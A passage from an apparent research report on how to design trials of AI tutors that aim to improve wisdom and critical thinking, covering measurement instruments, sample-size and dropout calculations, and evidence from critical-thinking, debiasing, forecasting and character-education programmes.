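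The same person's scores also varied a lot from one disagreement to the next. This accounted for 74% and 81% of the total variation in two US samples and 56% in Honduras. People were humbler, for instance, when they remembered being wrong. Researchers therefore learn little about someone from a single disagreement. In the English-speaking US sample, a person's scores in two disagreements correlated at between 0.25 and 0.32. By a standard formula for combining measurements, researchers would have to average about ten disagreements per person to reach a reliability of 0.8, a common target.

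Scores can also differ because people recall different kinds of disagreement. Honduran women reported less humility than men, but 20% of the women recalled disagreements with people of lower status, such as their children, compared with 10% of the men. Both sexes tended to report less humility in those cases. When Rudnev and colleagues took status into account, the gap between men and women was no longer significant. Similarly, a tutor that got its users thinking about their bosses instead of their children might raise their scores without making them humbler.

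These scales still depend on what people remember and admit. Someone who has used a humility tutor also knows that the right answer is to say they listen carefully.

### Answers to a dilemma

In the Berlin method, participants talk through somebody's problem and trained raters score the transcript, so the scores don't depend on self-ratings. Glück and colleagues asked participants what a person could consider and do when they realise they have not achieved what they once wanted. One of the five scoring criteria is handling uncertainty. A participant who does well on it might acknowledge that people's lives differ so much that it is hard to advise even a close friend.

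Rating answers this way takes a lot of work. Glück and colleagues trained ten students as raters, two for each criterion, and to save money they transcribed and scored only 94 of the 170 participants. The two raters for a criterion often disagreed, with correlations between 0.47 and 0.72, although the total across all ten raters was consistent. An AI model could now do the rating cheaply, but it might give higher scores to answers that sound like its own writing, and people who have spent two months talking to a chatbot may well write that way. Researchers would have to check its scores against those of human raters who don't know which participants used the tutor.

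Participants in Berlin studies usually don't know that the test is about wisdom, but users of a wisdom tutor will probably guess. This may affect their scores. Glück and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which telling people to give a wise answer made some of them do worse. Users may also have picked up phrases such as "it depends on what stage of life she's at", which could earn marks even if they haven't thought about the problem.

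People who give wise answers don't always behave wisely, as Glück admits of herself. The Berlin dilemmas may also overstate how wisely people reason about their own problems, because the dilemmas are about strangers. According to *The Wisdom Researchers and the Elephant*, people reason more wisely about a problem when they imagine it happening to someone else.

A dilemma used to measure wisdom has to suit the people answering it. *Thin-Slice Measurement of Wisdom* describes a version of the Berlin problem about advising a retiring teacher. It gave unreliable results with Chinese undergraduates, perhaps because students rarely have to give such advice. The choice of scoring criteria mattered less, since ratings on the Berlin criteria agreed well with ratings on a Chinese set.

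The philosopher Swartwood doubts that psychologists' tests measure practical wisdom, but allows that they may measure some of its prerequisites. If they do, they would still be useful, because it would be hard to argue that a tutor had made anyone wiser if it hadn't improved even those prerequisites.

### Tests of critical thinking and moral judgement

Multiple-choice tests need no raters. The Watson-Glaser Critical Thinking Appraisal, which employers in law and banking use in recruitment, has sections on inference, assumptions, deduction, interpretation and evaluating arguments, according to James Madison University's *Watson-Glaser Critical Thinking Appraisal (WGCTA)*. It has two versions that are supposed to be equivalent, so people can take one before a course and the other afterwards, as the University of Hong Kong's *Critical thinking assessment* explains.

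Air University's *RED Critical Thinking* includes a practice question in this style about the argument that 16-year-olds shouldn't vote because celebrities influence them. The answer marked correct is that the argument is weak, because people of all ages are influenced by something. But a thoughtful person might lose the mark by replying that teenagers could be easier to influence than adults.

Possin (2014) makes a similar complaint about the whole test in *Critique of the Watson-Glaser Critical Thinking Appraisal Test*. He argues that its instructions are ambiguous and misleading and its answer key contains mistakes, so knowing more logic could lower someone's score. Pearson, the test's publisher, reports more favourable evidence in *Watson-Glaser Critical Thinking Appraisal*, with good internal consistency among 147 working adults and scores that predicted course grades in one group of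 business students and another of 123 legal trainees. Both may be right, because a test with some bad questions can still rank people roughly by ability. But it is a poor way to detect a small improvement in someone's thinking if the improvement itself lowers their score.

The Halpern Critical Thinking Assessment uses everyday situations. In one question, a report finds that teenagers who smoke more get lower grades, and suggests that stopping them from smoking would improve their schoolwork. People first write their opinion of this, then choose from a list of answers. The written part shows whether they notice on their own that smoking may not be the cause of the lower grades, but somebody has to mark it. *The Halpern Critical Thinking Assessment* (2012) reports that scores predict real-world outcomes. These outcomes are more relevant to wisdom than course grades are, although they came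 from people's own reports of things that had gone wrong for them.

The Defining Issues Test, which the psychologist James Rest developed in the 1970s, assesses moral judgement. In its most famous story, Heinz considers stealing a drug he can't afford because it might save his dying wife. Readers say what he should do, but the main score depends on which considerations they find most important. They choose four from a list of twelve and rank them, with the ranks worth 4, 3, 2 and 1 points. If only a reader's first and third choices appeal to general moral principles, rather than self-interest or keeping the rules, the score for that story is (4 + 2) ÷ 10, or 60%.

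A tutor that always supplies the considerations could raise this score without helping anyone who faces a dilemma alone. The scoring may also favour some political views. In a 1983 experiment by Emler, Renwick and Malone, conservative students got higher scores when they answered as they thought a left-wing radical would, though their moral reasoning had presumably not improved in the few minutes between the two attempts.

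### Forecasts and false news

Nobody can look up whether Nadia should lend the money, but some of the beliefs behind her decision will turn out true or false. Suppose she gives a probability of 0.9 that her brother will start his new job on time, 0.7 that the landlord will accept payment in instalments, and 0.6 that her brother will repay the first $200 by Christmas. The first two happen and the third doesn't.

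The Brier score measures how far off she was. Each outcome counts as 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't:

Brier score = average of (forecast − outcome)²

- New job: (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01
- Instalments: (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09
- Repayment: (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36

The total is 0.46, and dividing by three gives a score of about 0.153. Lower scores are better, with 0 for a perfect forecaster and 0.25 for someone who answers 0.5 to everything. Squaring the errors penalizes confident mistakes heavily. If Nadia had said 0.9 for the repayment, that forecast alone would have added 0.81 to the total.

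Part of the Brier score reflects calibration, which is how closely people's confidence matches how often they are right. When a well-calibrated person says an event is 70% likely, it happens about 70% of the time. Three forecasts are far too few to check this, so imagine three people who each forecast the same 100 events, 60 of which happen.

| Forecaster | Forecasts | Events that happened | Brier score |
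|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 60% for all 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.24 |
| Ben | 90% for 50 of them, 30% for the other 50 | 45 of 50, and 15 of 50 | 0.15 |
| Cleo | 100% for Ben's first 50, 0% for the rest | 45 of 50, and 15 of 50 | 0.20 |

Ana and Ben are both perfectly calibrated, but only Ben can tell likely events from unlikely ones. Cleo separates the events as well as Ben does, but she is overconfident, which makes her score 0.05 worse. A tutor could bring it down to 0.15 just by teaching her to be less sure, without teaching her anything about the events. That would be an improvement in intellectual humility, measured without relying on her opinion of herself.

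Forecasting accuracy is a limited measure of wisdom. Luck has a large effect on it unless people make many forecasts, and some questions take months to resolve. People can also forecast well without being wise, as a con man may when he predicts his victims' behaviour.

The ability to tell true news from false is quicker to score. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026), participants decided whether pictures with headlines were real or fake. Such studies have to score real and fake items separately. If researchers scored only the fake items, a tutor that made its users suspicious of all news could look like a success.

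### Reports by people who know the person

Friends and relatives see how someone behaves when it matters. If Nadia's brother asked her for $4,000, a researcher might ask him whether she heard him out before she answered. But his opinion of her wisdom may depend on whether he got the money.

Glück and colleagues used newspaper and radio appeals to find 47 people whom others had nominated as wise. The nominees scored higher than a comparison group on all four wisdom tests. On the Berlin test, however, the gap was only marginally significant once the researchers controlled for education and vocabulary, so some nominees may simply have been well educated and articulate. The nominators also differed greatly in how well they knew their nominees.

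It would be better to ask several people who know the learner about specific behaviour, before and after the training, without telling them whether the learner had an AI tutor. This is hard to keep secret, since people talk about their chatbots. Friends may also be slow to notice a change, so their reports are more useful after six months than after two weeks.

These instruments have different weaknesses. Stock phrases can fool a rater but won't improve a forecast, and a good forecaster may still treat her family badly. A tutor that really improved people's judgement should raise scores on several of these instruments.

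### When to test

A trial needs at least four rounds. In the first, participants take a baseline test before using the AI. In the second, they work on a problem with the AI, which shows how well they do with help. In the third, they try a new problem straight away without the AI. In the fourth, several weeks later, they try another new problem, again without it.

Tests without AI can give different results depending on whether they come right after AI use or later. In sessions at weeks 0, 2 and 4, Rani and colleagues had participants judge news items alone, then with a chatbot, and then new items alone. Over the month, accuracy fell more in the tests right after the chatbot than in those at the start of a session. Rani and colleagues suggest that short-term dependence or tiredness may partly explain this. A delayed test avoids most of the tiredness and shows whether a gain lasts.

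The problems must be new, or participants could just repeat what the AI told them. But if the last problem is harder than the first, participants will seem to have got worse. Researchers can correct for this by giving half the participants problem A first and problem B last, and the other half the reverse. At least one problem should be of a different kind, to measure transfer. For example, someone who practised on family loans might get a dispute between two colleagues. Participants should also answer without prompts.

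Making sure that people work alone is harder than it used to be. In one of their online samples, Rudnev and colleagues removed 280 of 637 participants because they gave meaningless answers, such as "Good study" when asked to name a person, that probably came from bots. Answers from today's chatbots would be harder to spot. A participant at home can paste the dilemma into a chatbot and submit its excellent answer as their own, and people who have spent two months with an AI tutor may be the most tempted to do so. Testing people in an interview or a supervised room is safer but costs more.

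### Four groups to compare

Rani and colleagues had no group that went without the chatbot, so they can't rule out that its accuracy would have fallen over the month as well. A trial of a questioning tutor should assign people by chance to one of four groups, or arms:

- no AI and no exercise
- an equally long exercise without AI, such as answering printed questions about a dilemma
- an answering assistant
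- a questioning tutor

| Comparison | What a difference would suggest |
|---|---|
| Exercise and no exercise | Reflection helps even without AI |
| Answering assistant and no exercise | Getting answers from AI helps or harms later judgement |
| Questioning tutor and answering assistant | It matters how the AI behaves |
| Questioning tutor and exercise | The AI adds something to reflection |

The last comparison, between the tutor and the printed questions, is the most demanding, and it should matter most to a school deciding whether to pay for a tutor. If the delayed test showed an average gain of 0.3 points for the questioning tutor, 0.3 for the printed questions and none for the group with no exercise, the tutor would have worked, but no better than the printed questions.

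Mahjabin and Baten used an active control, an equally long conversation on an unrelated subject. This control doesn't show whether the chatbot was necessary, because the participants who discussed humility might have gained as much from reading and writing about it without the chatbot.

### Planted errors

A person with good judgement should also notice when an AI is wrong. Researchers can test this by having the AI give bad advice on purpose in some cases. Participants record their own answer, see the advice, and then give a final answer.

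Researchers can't tell good judgement from obedience when the AI is always right. Rani and colleagues excluded the 6 of 55 news items that their system had misclassified. In conversations about the rest, participants who started with the wrong answer changed it 81% of the time, and those who started with the right answer kept it 99% of the time. People who simply believed whatever the chatbot told them would have produced much the same figures as people with excellent judgement.

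A planted-error test must measure how often people follow good advice as well as bad. Suppose an AI gives advice on 20 cases and is deliberately wrong on 4. Someone who ignores all the advice accepts none of the errors but also loses 16 good suggestions. If Nadia follows 14 of the 16 good suggestions and 1 of the 4 bad ones, she has followed 87.5% of the good advice and 25% of the bad. The difference, 62.5 percentage points, measures how well she tells good advice from bad, and it would be zero if she had followed all 20 suggestions or ignored them all.

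Errors are harder to plant in a personal dilemma, where people can reasonably disagree about the right advice. The clearest ones are factual, such as a wrong notice period for an eviction. An AI could also leave out one person's interests or misreport something that person said earlier in the case. Frequent errors make participants suspicious, and as real systems make fewer mistakes, a test with one error in five becomes less realistic. If errors are rarer, researchers need more cases or more participants. They should use only invented dilemmas and tell participants about the errors afterwards.

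### How many people a trial needs

Small trials can easily miss a real effect. Researchers usually want 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting an effect of a given size if it exists. They usually also accept a 5% risk of a false alarm when it doesn't. With these conventions, the number of people needed in each arm is:

people per arm = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ (effect size)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. An effect size of 0.2 requires 15.68 ÷ 0.04, or 392 people per arm, which is 1,568 people across four arms. An effect of 0.5 would require only about 63 per arm, but expecting that much from a few weeks with a chatbot would be optimistic. The difference between a questioning tutor and printed questions could easily be as small as 0.1, which would require 1,568 people per arm, because halving the effect quadruples the number needed.

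A good baseline test reduces the number of people a trial needs, because it explains some of the differences between them. In the study by Brienza and colleagues, 290 people retook the Situated Wise Reasoning Scale at least two years later, and the two scores correlated at 0.48. If a trial's baseline predicted its final test equally well, the number needed would fall from 392 to 392 × (1 − 0.48²), or about 302.

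Schools usually have to assign whole classes, because pupils who sit together would share the tutor. This makes a trial much larger. Pupils in a class have the same teacher and influence one another, so 25 of them provide less information than 25 unrelated people. The intraclass correlation is the share of the variation in scores that lies between classes. If it is 0.1, the required number grows by this factor:

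1 + (25 − 1) × 0.1 = 3.4

Each arm then needs about 1,330 pupils in 54 classes, and a trial with four arms needs 216 classes. Few studies of AI tutors can be this large. A smaller trial may still detect a large effect, but a null result would be weak evidence that the tutor has no effect.

### Dropout and preregistration

People drop out of trials, especially when there is a test weeks later. Mahjabin and Baten got follow-up answers from 346 of their 400 participants. Rani and colleagues recruited 105 people, lost 28 before the end and excluded another 10 for failing attention checks, which left 67. If researchers expect to lose a fifth of their participants, they have to recruit 490 per arm to finish with 392.

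If people who score poorly are more likely to drop out of a study, the average score can rise even when the tutor has no effect, and recruiting more people doesn't fix this. Suppose 100 people use a questioning tutor, and half score 4 on a dilemma and half score 2, for an average of 3. The tutor changes no one's score, but its questions annoy the lower-scoring half, and 25 of them quit. The average of those who remain is 3.33, which could be mistaken for a gain of a third of a point. To guard against this error, researchers can report how many people left each arm and how those people scored at baseline. They can also try to test everyone, including those who stopped using the tutor, and count them in the arm they started in.

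Researchers can also mislead themselves when they have many results to choose from. Suppose a tutor has no effect and a trial uses six independent measures, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm. The chance that at least one shows a "significant" effect is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%. Wisdom research is especially vulnerable to this because it has many instruments that agree poorly with each other.

Preregistration is the usual remedy. Before collecting data, researchers publish their main measure, the number of participants, the rules for excluding people and the planned analysis. They can still explore other results, but readers can see which results the researchers predicted. In a Registered Report, such as *Skill and self-knowledge*, a journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish the study whatever the results, so disappointing results are less likely to go unpublished.

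For a trial of a questioning tutor, a sensible main measure would be the delayed test on new dilemmas, taken without AI and scored by raters who don't know which arm each participant was in. A self-rating of humility right after the last session would be far easier to collect, but much more likely to falsely suggest that the tutor worked.

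## Results of teaching critical thinking without AI

Researchers have tested teachers' efforts to improve people's thinking in hundreds of experiments, and the results give a benchmark for AI tutors. If a term with a good teacher raises students' scores by a third of a standard deviation, two weeks with a chatbot would be unlikely to raise them much more. Most of this research is about critical thinking, which is only part of wisdom, but some of it uses unusually objective tests.

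### Courses in critical thinking

The best-known synthesis is a 2015 meta-analysis by Philip Abrami and colleagues, who gathered 867 effect sizes from studies of critical-thinking teaching (one study can supply several). They excluded weaker evidence, such as studies that tested a single class before and after a course, with no comparison group. The remaining 341 effect sizes all came from experiments with a comparison group and a standardised test. The average was 0.30, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 62nd percentile.

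Results varied a lot around that average. In 80 of the 341 cases, students who got the special teaching did worse than the comparison group. Age made no significant difference. Clearing House Unterricht's *Critical Thinking as an Instructional Goal* (2023) gives an average effect of 0.37 for children aged 6 to 15 and 0.26 for undergraduates.

Abrami and colleagues also compared teaching methods, by looking at what the students in each experiment got more of than the comparison group did.

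| What students got more of | Average effect size | Number of effect sizes |
|---|---|---|
| Discussion | 0.23 | 43 |
| Realistic problems | 0.25 | 22 |
| Discussion and realistic problems | 0.32 | 45 |
| Discussion, realistic problems and mentoring | 0.57 | 19 |

Mentoring here means one-to-one work in which someone more expert shows the learner how to do something and corrects their mistakes. Mentoring did little by itself, and Abrami and colleagues suspect that it works by strengthening the other two. But the 0.57 figure comes from only 19 effect sizes, and the courses that produced them may also have been better in other ways.

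This is encouraging for designers of tutors that ask questions, because a chatbot can hold a discussion, set realistic problems and correct an individual student's mistakes. Lessons in which the teacher asked more questions had an average effect of 0.38. But the teachers were human, often with a class listening, and students may not try as hard to answer a chatbot.

The results also depended on the choice of test. The average effect on critical thinking about the course's own subject was 0.57, but it fell to 0.40 when researchers used only standardised tests. Teachers who write their own tests may unintentionally tailor them to what they taught.

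Newer reviews have not produced a more trustworthy average. *A Critical Analysis of Critical Thinking Interventions in Higher Education* (2025) covers 45 studies published between 2010 and 2023, 37 of which reported at least one benefit. This evidence is weak because only four of the studies were experiments that assigned students at random, and 24 relied entirely on students' self-reports. Benefits appeared in 11 of the 17 measures that required students to demonstrate their thinking, compared with 24 of the 30 that asked them to report on their own ability or attitudes. The reviewers wanted to calculate an average effect, but most of the studies left out the necessary figures.

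Sa'idah (2026) calculated an average effect size of 1.03 across 19 studies of newer teaching methods in mathematics and statistics. That would put the average student taught this way ahead of about 85% of the comparison group. The effect is more than three times the size of Abrami's and probably reflects the tests and comparison groups more than the teaching.

### Four years of college

Students may learn to think critically just by getting a degree, without a special course. Christopher Huber and Nathan Kuncel of the University of Minnesota pooled 71 research reports from a 48-year period. According to the American Educational Research Association's *Study Snapshot*, they estimated that four years of college would take a student from the 50th percentile in critical thinking to the 72nd. That corresponds to an effect size of about 0.58.

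Some of that gain may not come from college, since people also mature between 18 and 22 and might have learned to think more carefully in a job. The gains have also shrunk. A review cited in Slate Star Codex's *College And Critical Thinking* (2015) put the advantage of final-year students over first-years at one standard deviation in the 1980s and half of one in the 1990s. Huber and Kuncel also found a decline but didn't conclude that teaching had got worse. Students may now arrive with better skills, leaving less to gain, or colleges may be admitting more students who aren't ready to learn them.

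Many US students still finish college with weak skills in critical thinking, problem solving and writing. On a test of these skills, 58% of students starting college scored in the two lowest levels, as did 47% of those about to leave, according to Conversable Economist's *Higher Education and Critical Thinking* (2022). Even this modest difference would overstate the improvement if weaker students were more likely to drop out.

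Huber and Kuncel found that adding lessons aimed specifically at critical thinking, like those Abrami studied, didn't produce larger gains in the long run. Nursing students improved no more than other students, even though nursing programmes put particular stress on critical thinking.

The two meta-analyses are compatible, because a course could raise scores by 0.30 at the end of term and other students could catch up over the next three years. If the same happened with an AI tutor, a one-term trial would still show a success. Huber also points out that teaching critical thinking takes time away from reading, writing or mathematics.

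### Why subject knowledge matters

Daniel Willingham, a cognitive psychologist at the University of Virginia, argues in *Critical Thinking: Why Is It So Hard to Teach?* (2007) that people notice what a problem is about, such as baseball or medicine, and often miss its underlying structure. He therefore disputes the assumption behind many critical-thinking courses that students can learn to think well in general and then apply the skill to anything.

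One of his examples is a puzzle about a treasure hunter who must find the way back out of a cave with only a torch, a bag and a few other everyday things. The answer is to fill the bag with sand and leave a trail. About 75% of American students solved it, compared with 25% of Chinese students, presumably because the Americans had grown up with "Hansel and Gretel", which has the same structure, and not because they were better at reasoning in general.

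General advice, such as telling students to look for other explanations, doesn't help them think of any if they know nothing about the subject. Zhang (2026), in the Chinese newspaper article *Will AI Weaken Students' Critical Thinking?*, reports a similar view from the Dutch educational psychologist Paul Kirschner. Zhang adds that students may learn the difference between correlation and causation in class and still miss it in ordinary life.

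Experts have the same trouble outside their field, and sometimes inside it. *Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015) cites evidence that weather forecasters are well calibrated about rain but overconfident about general knowledge. Doctors, like patients, change their preference between equivalent treatments when outcomes are described as death rates instead of survival rates.

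If Willingham is right, learners will transfer a skill mainly to problems they already understand well enough to recognize the type. One experiment in the 2025 review fits this prediction. Students in a redesigned physics course improved more than a comparison group on a test of critical thinking about electricity and magnetism, but not on a general critical thinking test.

But critical thinking can't depend entirely on subject knowledge, because Abrami and colleagues found an average gain of 0.30 on general tests. In 1941, Edward Glaser, who co-developed the Watson-Glaser test, found that the attitude of wanting evidence for beliefs carried over most readily from one subject to another, while skill in applying logic depended on knowing the facts. Quintana and Schunn (2019) similarly hold that skills of argument apply across subjects but can't replace knowledge of them.

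Personal decisions may be an easier case than school subjects, because people know a lot about their own lives. Nadia knows more about her brother than any tutor does. Her difficulty is more likely to be noticing which general principle applies to him.

### Training in statistics

One such principle is the law of large numbers, which implies that small samples are unreliable. Nadia would be ignoring it if she concluded from two earlier loans that her brother repays half of what he borrows. The psychologist Richard Nisbett thought that people could learn rules like this in one setting and use them in others, because the rules apply to so many things.

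Fong, Krantz and Nisbett (1986) tested this by phoning students in a statistics course at home, supposedly for a survey about sport. They called some students at the start of the course and others at the end. One question was why baseball's Rookie of the Year usually does less well in his second season. An outstanding season normally depends partly on luck, and the player is unlikely to be as lucky the next year, though it is easy to blame pressure or complacency instead. The share of students who gave a statistical answer rose from 16% at the start of the course to 37% at the end.

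Nothing about the call reminded students of the course, so this is good evidence that what they learned transferred to everyday thinking. But the success was limited, since nearly two thirds still didn't give the statistical answer after a whole term, and the second call came while the course was fresh in their minds.

Fong and Nisbett (1991) taught people the law of large numbers using examples from either sport or ability testing, then gave them problems of both kinds. Immediately after the training, people did as well on the unfamiliar kind as on the kind they had practised. Two weeks later, they did worse on the unfamiliar kind than on the practised kind, although still better than people with no training.

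Longer study may improve reasoning. *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* describes research in which social-science students' statistical reasoning improved between the first and last years of college, and improved more than that of humanities or natural-science students. Social-science degrees usually include courses on drawing conclusions from messy evidence about people, which is close to what everyday judgement requires.

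### Games that teach people to avoid biases

A cognitive bias is a systematic error in judgement. Confirmation bias, for instance, is the habit of looking for evidence that supports what one already believes. If Nadia suspects that her brother is lying about his new job, she may search his messages for inconsistencies and never ask to see the offer letter, which could prove her wrong.

Morewedge and colleagues compared two ways of training people to reduce such biases in a single session. One was a 30-minute video that explained three biases and how to counter them. The other was a computer game lasting about an hour, in which players made decisions that tended to bring out the same biases. After each level, players saw how biased their choices had been and practised on new problems. A US intelligence research agency paid for the work because analysts make these errors too.

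Participants took tests of bias before the training, straight after it, and again 8 or 12 weeks later. City, University of London gives the average reductions in bias:

| Training | Straight after | 8 or 12 weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, game | 46% | 35% |
| First experiment, video | 19% | 20% |
| Second experiment, game | 32% | 24% |
| Second experiment, video | 25% | 19% |

The game worked better than the video in both experiments, and about three quarters of its effect remained at the later test. People also showed less bias on types of question the training hadn't covered. But they knew they were taking a test, and the questions were fairly short. Critics of this kind of training have long suspected that people use it only when something reminds them to.

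Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, tested people who had no such reminder. Business students at HEC Paris signed up for a session of the game, in which they search for a missing neighbour caught up in a fraud. Separately, a teacher on one of their courses gave them a case in which each student had to decide whether a motor racing team should race on a cold day. The potential winnings favoured racing, but two graphs, read together, showed that the engine was almost certain to fail at that temperature. Students could easily miss this if they stopped at the first graph. The case is modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*.

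Of the 108 students who hadn't yet played the game, 72.2% decided to race, which was the worse choice. Of the 182 who had played it, on average 18 days earlier, 58.8% decided to race. Sellier and colleagues report a 29% reduction in their abstract, but the drop from 72.2% to 58.8% is a reduction of about 19%. By a standard conversion, the effect size is about 0.33, close to the average that Abrami and colleagues found for courses that lasted far longer.

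Students picked their own sessions, so this was not a randomised trial, and more careful students might have signed up for earlier ones. Sellier and colleagues checked this by looking only at students who played within three days before or after the case. The gap was larger in that group: 48.0% of trained students chose to race, compared with 72.7% of the others. Students who played the game more than six weeks before the case did slightly worse than those who played it within eleven days, but 57 students were too few to show whether the effect fades.

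This is some of the best evidence that a short training course can change a decision in an unfamiliar setting, although most of the trained students still made the wrong choice.

Other trials of bias training suggest smaller gains. Briefly's *Can We Train Students' Brains to Be Less Biased?* reports on a 2025 meta-analysis of 54 randomised trials with nearly 11,000 students, which found a small but significant improvement. The University of Queensland (2025), where some of the researchers work, says that training on a range of biases helped most.

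Few researchers have checked whether such gains last or carry over to different tasks. *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions* (Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet, 2021) found only 12 studies that adequately tested people at least two weeks after training, and just one of those adequately tested transfer. *A large-scale study and six-month follow-up of an intervention* (2024) has since reported an encouraging result. Lessons meant to stop high-school students from seeing a cause where there is only coincidence still had an effect six months later, on a task with a different set-up and content. The underlying question was the same, though, so this is not evidence that the students had become better thinkers in general.

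### Forecasting tournaments

The same intelligence agency sponsored a forecasting tournament that ran from 2011 to 2015. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, recruited thousands of volunteers to estimate the probability of world events, such as whether a government would fall by a certain date. It randomly assigned some of them to a short training course that taught them, among other things, to start from how often similar events had happened before, to average several estimates, and to watch for common biases.

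The course took less than an hour. Chang, Chen, Mellers and Tetlock (2016) report that it improved Brier scores by 6% to 11% compared with the untrained group in each of the four years. An improvement of that size would lower a score of 0.20 to between 0.178 and 0.188. Philip Tetlock, who helped lead the project, and Dan Gardner write in *Superforecasting* (2015) that the benefit lasted for the whole tournament year.

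That is an impressive result for an hour of training. The trial was large and randomised, and it scored forecasts about many countries and subjects against what actually happened. But the course taught forecasting specifically, and participants practised it all year. Nobody showed that the trained forecasters handled their own affairs any better. The volunteers were also keen enough to spend months forecasting for fun, and the training might do less for reluctant students.

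### Argument mapping

An argument map is a diagram with a claim at the top and the reasons for and against it branching out below. Nadia's might have "I should lend the money" at the top, "he will lose the flat otherwise" as a reason, and beneath that the objection that the landlord might accept instalments. To draw it, she has to say what each reason is supposed to support.

Some of the largest reported gains in the field come from courses built around this exercise. Van Gelder, Bissett and Cumming (2004) had university students practise for 12 weeks and found that their reasoning improved greatly, with more practice linked to more improvement. Cullen, Fan and colleagues (2018) studied a seminar at Princeton University in which first-year students mapped difficult philosophical texts. Their scores on logical-reasoning questions from the US law-school admission test rose by 0.71 standard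 deviations compared with those of students who didn't take the seminar. Their essays also improved, according to markers who didn't know which ones came from the seminar.

These students weren't randomly assigned to the seminar, and those who chose it were probably keen to get better at analysing arguments. The questions dealt with new subjects, so the skill transferred to some extent, but the students had been analysing short arguments all term. They also got a lot of individual feedback from their teachers. The maps may simply have been a good way to get students to practise and to show teachers the students' mistakes.

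### What size of gain to expect

On a general test with a fair comparison group, a realistic gain is about 0.3 standard deviations. Larger gains occur mostly after months of practice with individual feedback, or on tests that resemble the lessons. An AI tutor whose students gained 0.3 on a delayed test, taken without the AI, would be doing about as well as human teachers have. By the formula in the previous section, a trial would need about 175 people per arm to detect a gain of that size reliably. A reported gain of a full standard deviation after a few weeks with a chatbot would be a reason to examine the test closely.

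How long the gains last is much less certain. The effects of several kinds of training have lasted for weeks or months, and forecasting training worked for most of a year in people who kept forecasting. There is little evidence about longer periods, and Huber and Kuncel's results suggest that students who didn't get the training may catch up.

Skills seem to carry over best when the new problem has the same structure as the old ones and the learner knows the subject well enough to recognise this. Stating the principle explicitly, practising it on varied examples and getting feedback on mistakes probably help too. The successful programmes tended to combine several of these, so it is hard to tell which made them succeed. A chatbot could supply all of them cheaply, including examples from the user's own life, but it would lose the benefit of variety if it kept returning to the same situation.

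## Results of character education, philosophy lessons and wisdom training

Character education tries to improve children's aims by teaching them to be more honest, fair, patient or kind. Aims are a part of wisdom that critical thinking courses mostly don't address and reasoning tests don't measure. Philosophy lessons for children, and exercises that help adults think about their own quarrels, also come closer to wisdom than a course in logic. The best trials of these programmes are large and careful, but much of the other research is poor.

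### Character education

Character education seems to help a little on average. *A comprehensive meta-analysis of character education programs* (Brown, McGrath and colleagues, 2023) pooled 214 studies that compared a programme with a control condition, with 307,512 participants in total. The average effect was 0.24 standard deviations, enough to move a child from the middle of the class to about the 59th percentile.

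Mentoring programmes and single sessions had larger effects than the rest. One session seems unlikely to improve a child's character more than a year of lessons. Researchers who run a single session probably tend to test people straight afterwards on what they have just heard, which may explain the larger effects. Brown and colleagues note that there were few single-session studies. They also found signs of selection bias, where studies with good results are more likely to be published. Correcting for it lowered the average effect, which remained positive and significant.

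The average also covers a very mixed set of programmes. Brown and colleagues counted "any program intended to foster positive student development", including schemes to prevent drug abuse. Success in keeping teenagers off drugs is weak evidence about their judgement.

Oldham and McLoughlin (2025) are much harsher about the field in *Character Education Research*, an unpublished paper for a conference of the Jubilee Centre for Character and Virtues at the University of Birmingham. The centre has produced more research on character education than any other institution, so the criticism comes from people sympathetic to the field. Oldham and McLoughlin reviewed 981 articles and concluded that 72% of the quantitative studies did not use a valid measure. (The counts in their chart, 163 out of 215, give 76%.) Their standard was lenient, since a study passed if at least half of its measures had undergone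 factor analysis, a statistical check on whether the questions in a scale group together as intended. A questionnaire could pass this check even if it measured only how children like to describe themselves.

Oldham and McLoughlin also looked at 103 studies that tested a programme. Of these, 43 had no comparison group, and 42 of the other 60 (70%) didn't assign participants at random. Only 7 of the 103 used an active control, so in most of the others the children may have responded to the extra attention rather than the programme itself.

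These figures don't apply directly to the 0.24 average, because Brown and colleagues left out studies with no control condition and searched more widely. But averaging studies, even two hundred of them, doesn't remove an error they share. For example, if keen teachers volunteer for a programme and researchers compare their pupils with everybody else's, the volunteers' pupils may do better because of their teachers rather than the programme.

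In 2016 a British association of school leaders and the publisher Pearson asked the National Foundation for Educational Research (NFER) to review how best to plan and deliver character education. According to NFER's *Character education*, its researchers dropped the review because the evidence was not robust enough to answer the questions, and published a reading list instead.

### Seven programmes in American schools

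*Character Education Found to Fall Short in Federal Study* (Sparks, 2010) describes a much stricter test of seven American programmes. A research company working for the US Department of Education randomly assigned 84 schools in six states to adopt one of the programmes or carry on as before. It followed more than 6,000 children from the start of third grade, at about age eight, to the end of fifth grade. Each year it checked 20 measures of their social and emotional skills, behaviour, schoolwork and opinion of the school.

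*Efficacy of Schoolwide Programs to Promote Social and Character Development* (Ruby and Doolittle, 2010) found no evidence that the programmes had improved children's social and character development. When all the programmes were analysed together, 2 of 60 comparisons were statistically significant, while about 3 would be expected by chance at the 5% significance level. When the programmes were analysed individually, 16 of 420 comparisons were significant, while about 21 would be expected by chance. Of those 16, 9 favoured the programme and 7 went against it.

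The programmes changed what teachers did. In the programme schools, 68% to 72% of teachers reported using a related activity to pursue a character goal, compared with 20% to 36% in the other schools. Because the other schools also provided some character education, the trial compared more of it with less. But the schools that followed their programme most faithfully did no better than those that followed it loosely.

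Some researchers who had studied the programmes objected. Brian Flay, who led research on one programme, Positive Action, and is married to its founder, told Sparks that effects take time to appear in poor neighbourhoods. Mark Greenberg, who had studied another, argued that most children have no behaviour problems, which makes an effect hard to see. The data partly support this second objection. When Ruby and Doolittle separated children by their initial level of risk, 41 of 270 comparisons were significant, about three times as many as expected by chance. They still concluded that the programmes had not improved results for particular groups of children. Ruby also pointed out that the local research teams had agreed to the design in advance and had expected the programmes to affect everyone.

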